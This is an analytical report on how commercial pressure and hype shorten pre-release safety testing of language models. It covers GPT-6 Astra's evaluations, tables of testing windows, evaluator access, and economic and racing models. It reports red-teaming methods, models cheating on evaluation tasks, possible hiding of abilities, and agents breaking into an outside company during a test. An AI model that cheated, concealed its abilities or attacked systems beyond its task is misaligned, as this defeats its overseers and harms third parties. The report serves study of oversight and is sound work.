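# How commercial pressure and hype work against testing language models before release and adopting them with care

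## What does thorough scrutiny before release involve, and what does it cost?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from huge collections of text and then produce text. Current ones also write software, browse the web and work through long tasks with little supervision. Developers are the companies that train and release these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Adopters are the organisations, from banks to news outlets, that use a model in their own work or products. Adopters can rarely examine a model's inner workings, so they rely heavily on what the developer learned about the model before selling it.

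Pre-release evaluation means testing a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before customers or the public can use it. Several leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which tests and protections different capabilities require. At release they usually publish a system card, which reports the model's tests and known risks. External evaluators, which are private or governmental bodies outside the developer, run some of the tests, mostly because the developer has chosen to give them access.

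All of this takes money, and much of it takes weeks. The developer also bears a cost of delay, which is what it loses each week the model stays off the market.

### One model on its way to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after early tests had disrupted its schedule. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said on 7 August that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. In OpenAI's safety framework, that level includes models that can, among other things, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

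Many capability tests run automatically. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into an attack. Astra got full marks, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a reason to distrust the score, which is that the model may have seen these flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and broke in using that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, 20 of them according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On that test, Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

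OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating-system kernel in a laboratory setting. They could supervise for safety but not give hints. Astra broke the browser in 29 hours, but the experts afterwards noticed that their build lacked some of the commercial version's protections. Adapting the attack to that version took another 12 hours. Astra broke the kernel within 12 hours. OpenAI treats all such results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since longer runs or better tools might reveal more.

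A model that refuses to answer looks less able than it is. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. Counting its refusals as correct raised the score to 90%. This is one reason testers ask for versions of a model without the usual safety training.

In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try to talk the model into helping cause harm. OpenAI used both people and automated attackers, some of which adjust their approach after each reply. It ran its standard attack tests without the filters used in the commercial product, so the filters could not hide weaknesses in the model itself. OpenAI reported that on a set of prompts designed to extract forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

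The safeguards also need testing, both for whether they let harm through and for whether they block legitimate work. For example, security staff often write a small demonstration attack to prove that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of such requests under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under a special access programme for defenders.

External evaluators tested pre-release versions of Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested the model's biological knowledge, its performance on multi-step biology tasks and its refusals. Irregular, a security company, set 226 hacking challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, but Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. In OpenAI's own long runs, the model had succeeded against hardened targets. The targets differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but someone who read only Irregular's results would have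 underestimated what Astra could do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined how easily an overseer could follow the model's reasoning. It did not complete its tests on multi-step tasks, and it noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

Fixing a weakness calls for another round of tests, because a change that closes one gap can open another. OpenAI re-ran attacks that had worked in earlier testing periods and added new ones. This new wave of red-teaming was still under way on 1 September, two days before the release. Automated attackers did at least part of the work, which is presumably how it fitted into the schedule. An internal advisory group made a recommendation based on a fuller, unpublished report, and the company's leadership made the decision. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by "a certain number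 of weeks", partly because of a security incident in July. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected some of the system card's health scores after finding a misconfigured test.

### Calendar time and computing power

Some of these steps go faster if a developer spends more, and others hardly do. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, in which the industry body Frontier Model Forum describes its members' practice, gives rough durations. Comparing a new model with an older one on automated benchmarks takes days, and that is often enough for a model well behind the frontier. If it isn't, testers check whether the model removes a particular bottleneck to serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the team receives the model, and longer if something unexpected turns up. These are developers' own figures, and the accompanying examples come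 from models of early 2025. Since then, agents (models that act through tools over many steps) have taken on much longer tasks.

Trials with human participants give more direct evidence. Testers give one group of novices a model and another group only ordinary online resources, then compare how far each gets through a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. They have to recruit people, train them where necessary and watch them at a laboratory bench, and extra processors don't speed this up. The Frontier Model Forum calls such studies "extremely resource intensive" and suggests running them periodically and applying the results to similar models. OpenAI did something close to this with Astra. It drew on earlier laboratory studies, applied the protections for a high biological risk as a precaution, and noted that further studies might change the verdict. A developer that cannot wait for a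 slow test can treat the model as if it had failed, provided the developer already has protections strong enough for that case.

Drawing out a model's full ability depends partly on how much computing a test allows. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks in the institute's cyber suite only when given budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some of those only at 50 million. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI also estimated how long a task, measured by the time it takes a skilled human, a model can complete four times in five. For the best models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised that estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. A test that stops early can therefore make a model look several times less capable than it is. But on a set of medical questions, every model's performance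 levelled off within its usual budget.

Time is partly what limits thorough testing. A developer can pay for a hundred short attempts and run them in parallel, but the steps of one long attempt, in which the agent explores, fails and corrects itself, have to run in sequence, as they did in Astra's 29 hours on the browser. If the set-up proves faulty, the whole attempt has to start again.

The bills are easier to pin down. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, collects prices for published test protocols:

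| Test | What one evaluation covers | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | one agent on a set of general-assistant tasks | up to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | one agent in 75 machine-learning competitions of 24 hours each | $5,500 |
| PaperBench | one agent replicating 20 research papers | $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 benchmarks, one run each | $40,000 |
| The same, with eight runs each | | $320,000 |

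The last row matters because single runs mislead. On one customer-service test, the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs. Prices also depend on the model being tested and the software around it, so these figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. They are small compared with the $50 million to $100 million that the same article gives for training a leading model. A large developer is therefore probably less concerned about the computing bill for standard tests than about the weeks they take. For a university group or a small nonprofit, the bill can be too high to run the tests at all.

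Retesting is also hard to schedule, because developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. A team that starts early tests a version that differs from the released one, but waiting for the final version leaves little time for testing. Some developers try to test a near-final version and then use automated checks to confirm that later changes were small. The Frontier Model Forum says that these techniques are not yet reliable, so developers leave a margin for what may change.

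### What external evaluators have to work with

The same time pressure is worse for outside evaluators, who start later and know less about the model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new methods, build software suited to the model or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. Reported evaluation periods have often been even shorter, such as about a week for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

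Evaluators need sufficient access to the model as well as time. With black-box access, they can send questions and read answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and white-box access exposes the whole system. Better access can partly make up for a short testing period, since those probabilities give a steadier estimate from fewer samples, but Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators need time to use the extra material. For the developer, each increase in access requires staff to supervise the work and brings some risk of leaked secrets, and a longer testing period may delay the release. Charnock and colleagues think established practices from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site document rooms, can contain most of the risk of leaks, but these measures do much less to prevent a delay.

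OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms for outside evaluators. OpenAI offers them early versions of its models, in some cases with fewer safeguards, and compensates them with money or free use of the models, whatever they find. Evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI must review and approve their work before publication. Compensating them regardless of their findings removes one obvious conflict of interest, but the approval rule still gives OpenAI a say over what the public learns, even if the rule's stated purpose is to protect secrets and catch errors.

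By July 2026 evaluators were complaining that they could not keep up. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that a cap on how much they can send through it stops them from finishing large tests. Larger tests also need more computing than some evaluators can afford. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, received a request for a harder cyber test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy those flaws on a market where, he said, the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A developer told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, an odd suggestion given that models under test had broken into a real company that month.

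These accounts come from people with an interest in better access, and they don't measure how common each problem is. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, attributed most of the problems to developers granting access voluntarily, which means evaluators have "to stay on their good side".

### Scrutiny before and after the release date

The July 2026 break-in also weakened the idea that models pose no danger until testing is over. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation, with no customer involved. Fortune reports that OpenAI did not know about it for a week.

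Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model before, or without, releasing it. Staff may give a new model access to the company's code for months while the public knows nothing about it. After the incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It also introduced tests of Astra's behavior that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more staff could work with the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discusses safeguards "across all stages of the training process".

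Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He is right about models that might act against instructions or that a capable thief might steal. But the release date still matters a great deal for misuse by people with few resources, who mostly need a product they can sign up for. Testing also continues after release, because users find new ways to get more out of a model within months, and the launch-day results become out of date.

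### The adopter's own questions, and hype

A bank cannot learn from these tests whether the model will read its loan files correctly, because developers look for dangerous capabilities and for conduct that would be unacceptable anywhere. An adopter needs a pilot, a limited trial with measured results before wider use, to find out how often the model makes mistakes on the adopter's documents and how much harm those mistakes do. A system card is a poor substitute. OpenAI built some of its safety tests from hard cases and warns that their error rates do not represent average use. Protections also vary with the set-up. The monitor that checks Astra for unauthorised actions does not cover one of the interfaces through which companies can connect to the model.

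When such evidence is missing, people fill the gap with hype, meaning claims or expectations about a technology that go beyond the evidence available at the time. A claim can therefore be hype even if it later turns out to be true. A perfect score on ExploitBench supports the claim that Astra is very good at exploiting known flaws, but on its own, with the answers possibly in the training data, it could not support the claim that Astra can break any browser. Modest scores can mislead too. In the original version of one airline customer-service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

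## How long do developers test their models, and has competition shortened the time?

The best-known evidence that developers have cut testing time is a Financial Times report from 11 April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups "just days" for evaluations. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, attributes this to eight people familiar with the matter. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had six months of testing. One current tester told the newspaper that OpenAI should now be more cautious and called its approach "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

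The complaints also covered missing tests. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse by training a copy of the model further on custom data to see how much it could help with, say, a biological weapon. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report on o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, included one such result for the older GPT-4o and none for newer models.

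In the replies these outlets printed, OpenAI did not give a different number of days. It said that automation had made its testing more efficient and that no common standard requires the extra training. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred it to OpenAI's updated safety framework.

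An earlier case is better documented because OpenAI confirmed the main fact. In the spring of 2024, the company's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o, and the company invited staff to a launch party before testing began. GPT-4o was the first major test of OpenAI's new safety framework. Three people told the Washington Post, in an article also carried by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests.

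A representative of the team that tested OpenAI's GPT-4o said the tests took a single week, which he called sufficient but "squeezed". To prepare, the team rehearsed in the weeks before, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the company's internal advisory group that it would have little time to study the results. If the tests found something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested, so a bad result could have changed which version was released, though probably not the date. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners, admitted that the launch had been stressful, and said it would allow more time in future.

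### Testing windows from 2023 to 2026

A testing window is the time between evaluators' first access to a model and its release. Few published figures measure exactly that. Some count the days evaluators had access, others count the days they spent working, and a few cover a whole testing programme.

The Substack author miclchen had an AI model collect the figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* from system cards and evaluators' reports, then spot-checked and corrected them. Table entries that rest on this list alone deserve somewhat less confidence than the others. The evaluation nonprofit METR has published a day-by-day record for one model, SecureBio gives its dates for another, and OpenAI states the length of METR's work in the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini. CAISI, also in the table, is AISI's American counterpart.

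| Model and release | Who tested | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI's testers | six months | City AM |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | outside groups | "a number of weeks" | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | one week | Sun Journal |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | red-teamers | about two and a half months before launch, then until late June | miclchen |
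| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about a week for most of the work | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | access a week before release | METR |
| o3, April 2025 | staff and outside groups | "just days" | *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | OpenAI; miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | outside evaluators | one week | Charnock and colleagues |
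| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | access four weeks before release, three weeks of work | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | access seven days before release | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | eight days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | one week, with at least two to three days of red-teaming | miclchen |
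| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | three working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | one week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | eight days | SecureBio |

The contrast between six months of testing for GPT-4 and days for o3 is weaker than it looks. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before release, so the six months probably cover the whole process of finding and fixing problems. The week for GPT-4o covers one set of tests under the safety framework. Including the red-teamers' time, GPT-4o had about two and a half months of testing before launch. That is still much less than GPT-4 had, but comparing one week with six months would overstate the cut, putting it at 96%.

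METR's testing periods for OpenAI's models make a fairer comparison, since the same group did broadly similar work each time. Within a single year, its time rose from a week with GPT-4.5 to 15 days with o3, by OpenAI's count, and four weeks with GPT-5, then fell to about two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming. The four weeks with GPT-5, from 10 July to 7 August 2025, equal the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice.

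The drop in testing time after GPT-5 does not necessarily mean that OpenAI had become less careful, since a small advance arguably calls for less testing than a large one. Under AEF-1, a 2025 standard for AI evaluations, at least 20 business days are often necessary when a system is substantially new. METR considered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5. It estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about 2 hours 40 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

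AISI's time with Anthropic's models is harder to explain this way. It received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before the launch, which Anthropic described as "fairly short notice". It tested Opus 4.5 for eight days in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 for only three working days the following February. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second two days later. It then declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop. These are only three models from one developer, and Anthropic may have run its own tests for much longer. But Apollo's refusal is direct evidence that it had too little time to reach a verdict.

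Anthropic released these three models at intervals of 56 and 73 days. Giving outsiders 20 business days with a near-final version would have taken half of the first interval and more than a third of the second. Developers can reduce the delay by starting the tests during training, but the tested version is then more likely to differ from the released one, so a longer testing window is not always better.

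The most recent complaints are consistent with the shorter entries in the table. In July 2026, some evaluators told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They did not name the developers or models, so nobody can check their claim against the table. When AISI remarked on limited testing time for GPT-6 Astra in September, it did not give a number of days.

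### How much testing fits into a day

In its defence, OpenAI says a day of testing now achieves more than it used to, and the argument has some merit. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had agents attempt 170 tasks, then used another model, GPT-5, to search 385 of the runs for signs of cheating. GPT-5 flagged 27 runs, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them. Staff would have needed much of a two-week testing window to read all 385 runs themselves.

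Evaluators have also gained better access, which partly makes up for a short testing window. When METR evaluated o3, it found no sign in the outputs that the model was deliberately hiding its abilities, but said that outputs alone would not necessarily reveal this. Four months later, OpenAI let METR see GPT-5's reasoning and answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model. METR said in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that both raised its confidence in the results. METR (2026) reports that for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in mid-2026, OpenAI supplied the final version, the unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

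Automation helps less with work that depends on human judgement. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same software. It estimated that the model could handle tasks of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither estimate robust, and doing more runs per day would not have settled which one to believe.

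SecureBio divided the work similarly during its eight days with GPT-5.5. It ran each automated question set at least ten times, and three biologists spent about 22 hours in total in open-ended conversation with the model. They found that rewording a request could weaken the model's refusals, but SecureBio did not systematically test how far a determined user could weaken them this way.

METR's record for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also shows that evaluators may be able to use little of their time with a model. METR received an early version on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. It learned on 11 November that the later version would count as final, and on 12 November that a bug might have distorted the results and that it should ideally repeat the evaluations. Except for those that clearly concern the early version, all the results in METR's published report date from after that warning. Of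 its two weeks of access, METR had two days after the warning before it sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November, and five more before it published on 19 November.

Evaluators often work on a checkpoint, a version saved while the developer is still changing the model. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that relying on checkpoints was bad practice, and OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* states that red-teaming and two human studies of persuasion used a near-final version, while all other tests used the final one. For o3, OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final candidates, but METR's results came from the early ones. The tests on earlier versions in effect ended before the model was finished.

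### Late reports and missing dates

Some developers have released models before publishing the documents describing their tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, in April. It explained the delay by saying that the March version was experimental. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one in August. OpenAI had a card ready when it released o3, but added a section on the model's reasoning about a week later, on 24 April.

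A company may finish testing on time and write up the results slowly, so a late document does not prove that the tests were short or skipped. But adopters who signed up before the document came out had to trust the testing without seeing the results. Calling a release experimental makes little difference to them if they can already use the model.

Evaluators have become quicker to publish. In the list of evaluations accompanying METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the report on GPT-4o is dated almost three months after the model's launch, and the one on Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than a month after. METR's reports on GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 appeared on launch day. Faster publication helps adopters, but an evaluator that publishes on launch day has to finish its analysis within the testing period before release.

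Developers still choose whether to disclose how long testing lasted. miclchen's table includes only models with a stated or approximate duration, and miclchen warns that many others had outside tests of unknown length, so the table may not represent the industry. METR dated every step of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but gives no access dates in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had the right to approve both reports. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.

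Even less is public about how long developers run their own tests. The table's figures for OpenAI's internal testing all come from newspapers. This gap is serious because developers usually have the model first and know the most about it. A week of outside testing is a reasonable second check after three months of internal testing, but if the developer has also had only a week, the model is released largely unexamined.

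*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that developers publish two durations for each new generation of models: the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the time an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents were fixed beforehand. The proposal addresses what the paper calls review debt, which builds up when a developer trains or releases the next generation before anyone has properly assessed the serious uncertainties left over from the last one. The paper doesn't claim that checking must take less time than building. A developer could publish both numbers without waiting for a law or for its rivals.

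### Did rivals cause the haste?

o3 is the only one of these cases in which insiders name competitors as the reason. The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The sources were anonymous and were giving their view of management's motives, and their account of the timing is hard to reconcile with the 15 days METR had. Both could be true if internal teams or other outside groups had less time than METR. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke under his own name, but his remark that the companies are "all in a rush" was about the industry, not this release.

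The GPT-4o case is stronger evidence that a developer rushed its testing, but weaker evidence that competition was the reason. OpenAI confirmed the short test, and the launch date clearly came from the company's leaders. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, described safety work rushed to meet a shipping date. Jan Leike, who resigned as a safety leader days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But none of the people in the Washington Post's account says that a competitor's plans determined the date. A company with no serious rivals could also set a launch date and stick to it, because customers want the product and each week of delay costs revenue.

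No published source explains why Anthropic's testing windows were short. Anthropic may have been racing OpenAI and Google, finished the models late, or chosen to keep near-final versions inside the company for as long as possible. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, part of the lost testing time was due to a suspected bug that made METR's earlier results unreliable.

In the July 2026 complaints, the description of American developers as racing to get models to market comes mostly from Axios. Lawrence Chan attributes the short testing windows to access being voluntary. Competition could still be the underlying cause, because developers in a race have more reason to limit access. But if Chan is right, a rule guaranteeing access could lengthen the windows even if the race continued.

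Nor does competition always win. OpenAI had plenty of rivals in the summer of 2026 and still delayed GPT-6 Astra.

Proving that a rival shortened a test would require the developer's testing plans from before and after the rival's announcement, or internal messages that connect the announcement to the shorter test. None of the cases above includes either. There is good evidence that some testing periods have been short and that launch dates have limited testing. The evidence that competition contributed to this is suggestive for OpenAI in 2025 and thin for most other releases.

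The number of releases may matter as much as the time spent testing each one. According to NDTV, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted 16 models launched by ten leading Chinese AI companies in September 2026. NDTV estimates that the major American developers launched or updated 10 to 12 or more that month, including variants. Together, that is more than one release per working day, though the two counts don't measure the same thing and one month cannot establish a trend.

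Few evaluators could keep up with that pace. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, METR warns that it may measure some models late or skip them because its capacity is limited. METR lists nine reports on particular models or pairs of models in 2025 and two in the first nine months of 2026, although by then it was also assessing developers' risks more broadly. A crowded market can therefore reduce the scrutiny each model gets even if no developer shortens its testing period, because evaluators may be busy with other developers' models.

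## Why does competition shorten testing even when every developer would prefer more?

Software companies had to choose between more testing and an earlier release long before language models existed. In 1980, Okumoto and Goel proposed a way to calculate when to stop testing from three costs: fixing a fault before release, fixing one after release, and a week of testing. *Importance of Release Time Determination for Success in Software Development Projects* (Deiva Preetha and Ramasamy, 2016) reviews this method and its successors. A fault usually costs much more to fix after release, but each week of testing finds fewer faults than the last because fewer are left. The company should stop testing when the money saved by catching a week's faults before release falls to the cost of that week's testing. If a week of testing costs $10,000 and each late fix costs an extra $2,000, it should stop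 at five faults a week.

A simplified version fits a developer with a finished language model. Let c be its cost of delay per week, D the loss it expects from faults if it does no testing, and λ the speed at which tests find faults. After t weeks of testing, the developer's total expected cost is

c·t + D·e^(−λt)

The first term grows every week and the second shrinks. The total is lowest when one more week would save exactly what it costs, which happens at

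t* = (1/λ)·ln(λD/c)

If λD is no greater than c, even the start of testing costs more than it saves, and the best t is zero.

The numbers in this table are invented. At λ = 0.25, a week of testing finds and removes about 22% of the faults still present.

| Case | c per week | D | λ | Best testing time | Faults left at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $25m | $400m | 0.25 | 5.5 weeks | 25% |
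| Delay costs twice as much | $50m | $400m | 0.25 | 2.8 weeks | 50% |
| Delay costs four times as much | $100m | $400m | 0.25 | none | 100% |
| D includes harm to everyone | $25m | $4bn | 0.25 | 14.8 weeks | 2.5% |
| Tests work twice as fast | $25m | $400m | 0.5 | 4.2 weeks | 12.5% |
| Faster tests and costlier delay | $50m | $400m | 0.5 | 2.8 weeks | 25% |

When a week's delay costs the developer $100m but the first week of testing saves it only about $88m, it releases the model untested. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) draws the same conclusion from Okumoto and Goel's original model. The formula applies even without a rival, because a promised launch date or a queue of paying customers also raises c, the cost of delay.

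Faster tests shorten the window and still leave fewer faults, which supports OpenAI's argument that automation lets it test in less time. But the window is 2.8 weeks in two rows of the table, and the developer releases the model with half its faults remaining in one row and a quarter in the other. Someone who knows only that the window has shrunk from 5.5 weeks to 2.8 therefore cannot tell whether testing has become worse.

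The formula is crude. It assumes that tests find every fault at the same rate, which Deiva Preetha and Ramasamy say does not hold in practice. They also say that a few faults in heavily used parts of a program can cause more failures than many faults elsewhere. With a language model, one reliable way to extract help with a biological weapon could do more harm than thousands of wrong answers. The formula also leaves out cases where tests show that a developer should not release a model at all. The example can show whether each pressure lengthens or shortens testing, but the numbers of weeks in it are not estimates for any real model.

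### Releasing first and repairing later

Software vendors can also fix faults after release. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a vendor that chooses when to release a program and how much to invest in patches, the repairs it sends to existing customers. Sending a finished patch to another customer costs almost nothing, whereas a carmaker has to pay for every car it recalls. The vendor therefore has a reason to release a buggier product early and patch it when it has more customers. Investing more in patching lets it enter the market earlier.

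Most developers run their language models on servers they control, so they can repair a model for all customers at once. This lowers D in the formula and shortens the best testing time. But a patch cannot undo an attack that has already succeeded, and a developer that has published a model's files cannot retrieve them.

In the published version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is presumably because customers would gain from an earlier release and the monopolist cannot charge them for all of that gain. The 2003 version adds a competitor. The firm whose product customers value more then always releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first but more patching afterwards. So competition can shorten testing and still leave customers better off. This argument is much weaker for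 people who never bought the product, because they bear some of the risk and get few of the benefits.

### Two developers and one market

Suppose the developer in the invented example has a rival, and each week of delay costs either of them $25m in missed sales, whatever the other does. The one that releases later also loses $25m in customers to the other for every week between the two releases. For a developer deciding alone, delay therefore costs $50m a week, and it tests for 2.8 weeks. If both waited another week, neither would lose customers to the other, so the week would cost each only $25m. If they decided together, they would do best to test for 5.5 weeks each.

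If each developer earns $1,000m before these costs, the expected profits are as follows:

| | B tests for 5.5 weeks | B tests for 2.8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for 5.5 weeks** | A $761m, B $761m | A $692m, B $800m |
| **A tests for 2.8 weeks** | A $800m, B $692m | A $731m, B $731m |

A earns $39m more with the shorter test whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore test for 2.8 weeks and earn $731m, although both would prefer the $761m they would earn if they both tested for longer. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Developers can end up testing less even when their managers sincerely want more testing and don't underestimate the risk.

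Some critics dispute that real races have these payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a similar table for a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, then argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. If B copies whatever A does, A is choosing between $761m with the longer test and $731m with the shorter one.

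Developers release models repeatedly, so B can respond to one short test by A with short tests at every later release. If B does, A gains $39m once and then loses $31m at each later release. In this example, cheating pays only if A values each release at less than about 56% of the one before it. But B has to notice the short test first, and developers often do not publish how long their tests lasted. A developer that expects one release to decide who wins the market also has little reason to care about later releases.

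### Harm borne by others

In the invented game, the race costs each developer only $31m, but outsiders lose far more. Suppose an untested model would cause $4bn of expected harm, of which $400m falls on its developer. Cutting the test from 5.5 weeks to 2.8 raises the share of faults that remain from 25% to 50%, and expected harm from $1bn to $2bn. The developer bears $100m of the increase and everyone else bears $900m.

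Even if the two developers agreed to stop racing and both kept the agreement, they would test for only 5.5 weeks, because neither pays for most of the damage. A developer that had to pay for all of it would test for 14.8 weeks. Competition and unpaid harm are therefore separate causes of short testing, and a remedy for one can leave the other in place. How much each matters depends on figures that nobody has measured well. The 14.8-week figure also leaves out what the public loses by waiting. If delay costs everyone a combined $100m a week, the best testing time falls to 9.2 weeks.

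Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people inside. They expect AI to cause many such harms. A biased program that helps courts decide whom to hold before trial mostly hurts the accused, who did not choose it. Likewise, the July 2026 break-in hit Hugging Face, which was not the developer running the test.

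Large disasters add another problem, because a company cannot lose more than it has. An expected harm of $4bn might be a one-in-ten chance of a $40bn disaster. A developer with $20bn would have an expected loss of only $2bn, so in the example it would test for 12 weeks, even if the law made it liable for all the harm.

### More teams and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with any number of teams and a single prize. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, calculated as ability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works; otherwise, the system causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the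 teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n equally matched teams, it would have won anyway only one time in n, so each team has less to fear from its own carelessness as n grows. The resulting safety level is μ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the highest ability a team can have. When μ is high, skill matters more in winning than cutting corners does.

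For e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worth taking. If each team knows only its own ability, the weak ones gamble. If all abilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it can maintain only as much safety as its lead over the second team allows. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more removes the danger. With more teams, the top two are usually closer in ability.

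Adding teams does not always raise the risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own ability and μ is 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because the winner among five is less likely to be a weak team that gambled. Lowering enmity always reduces the risk. With five teams that don't know any team's ability, including their own, and μ = 2, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

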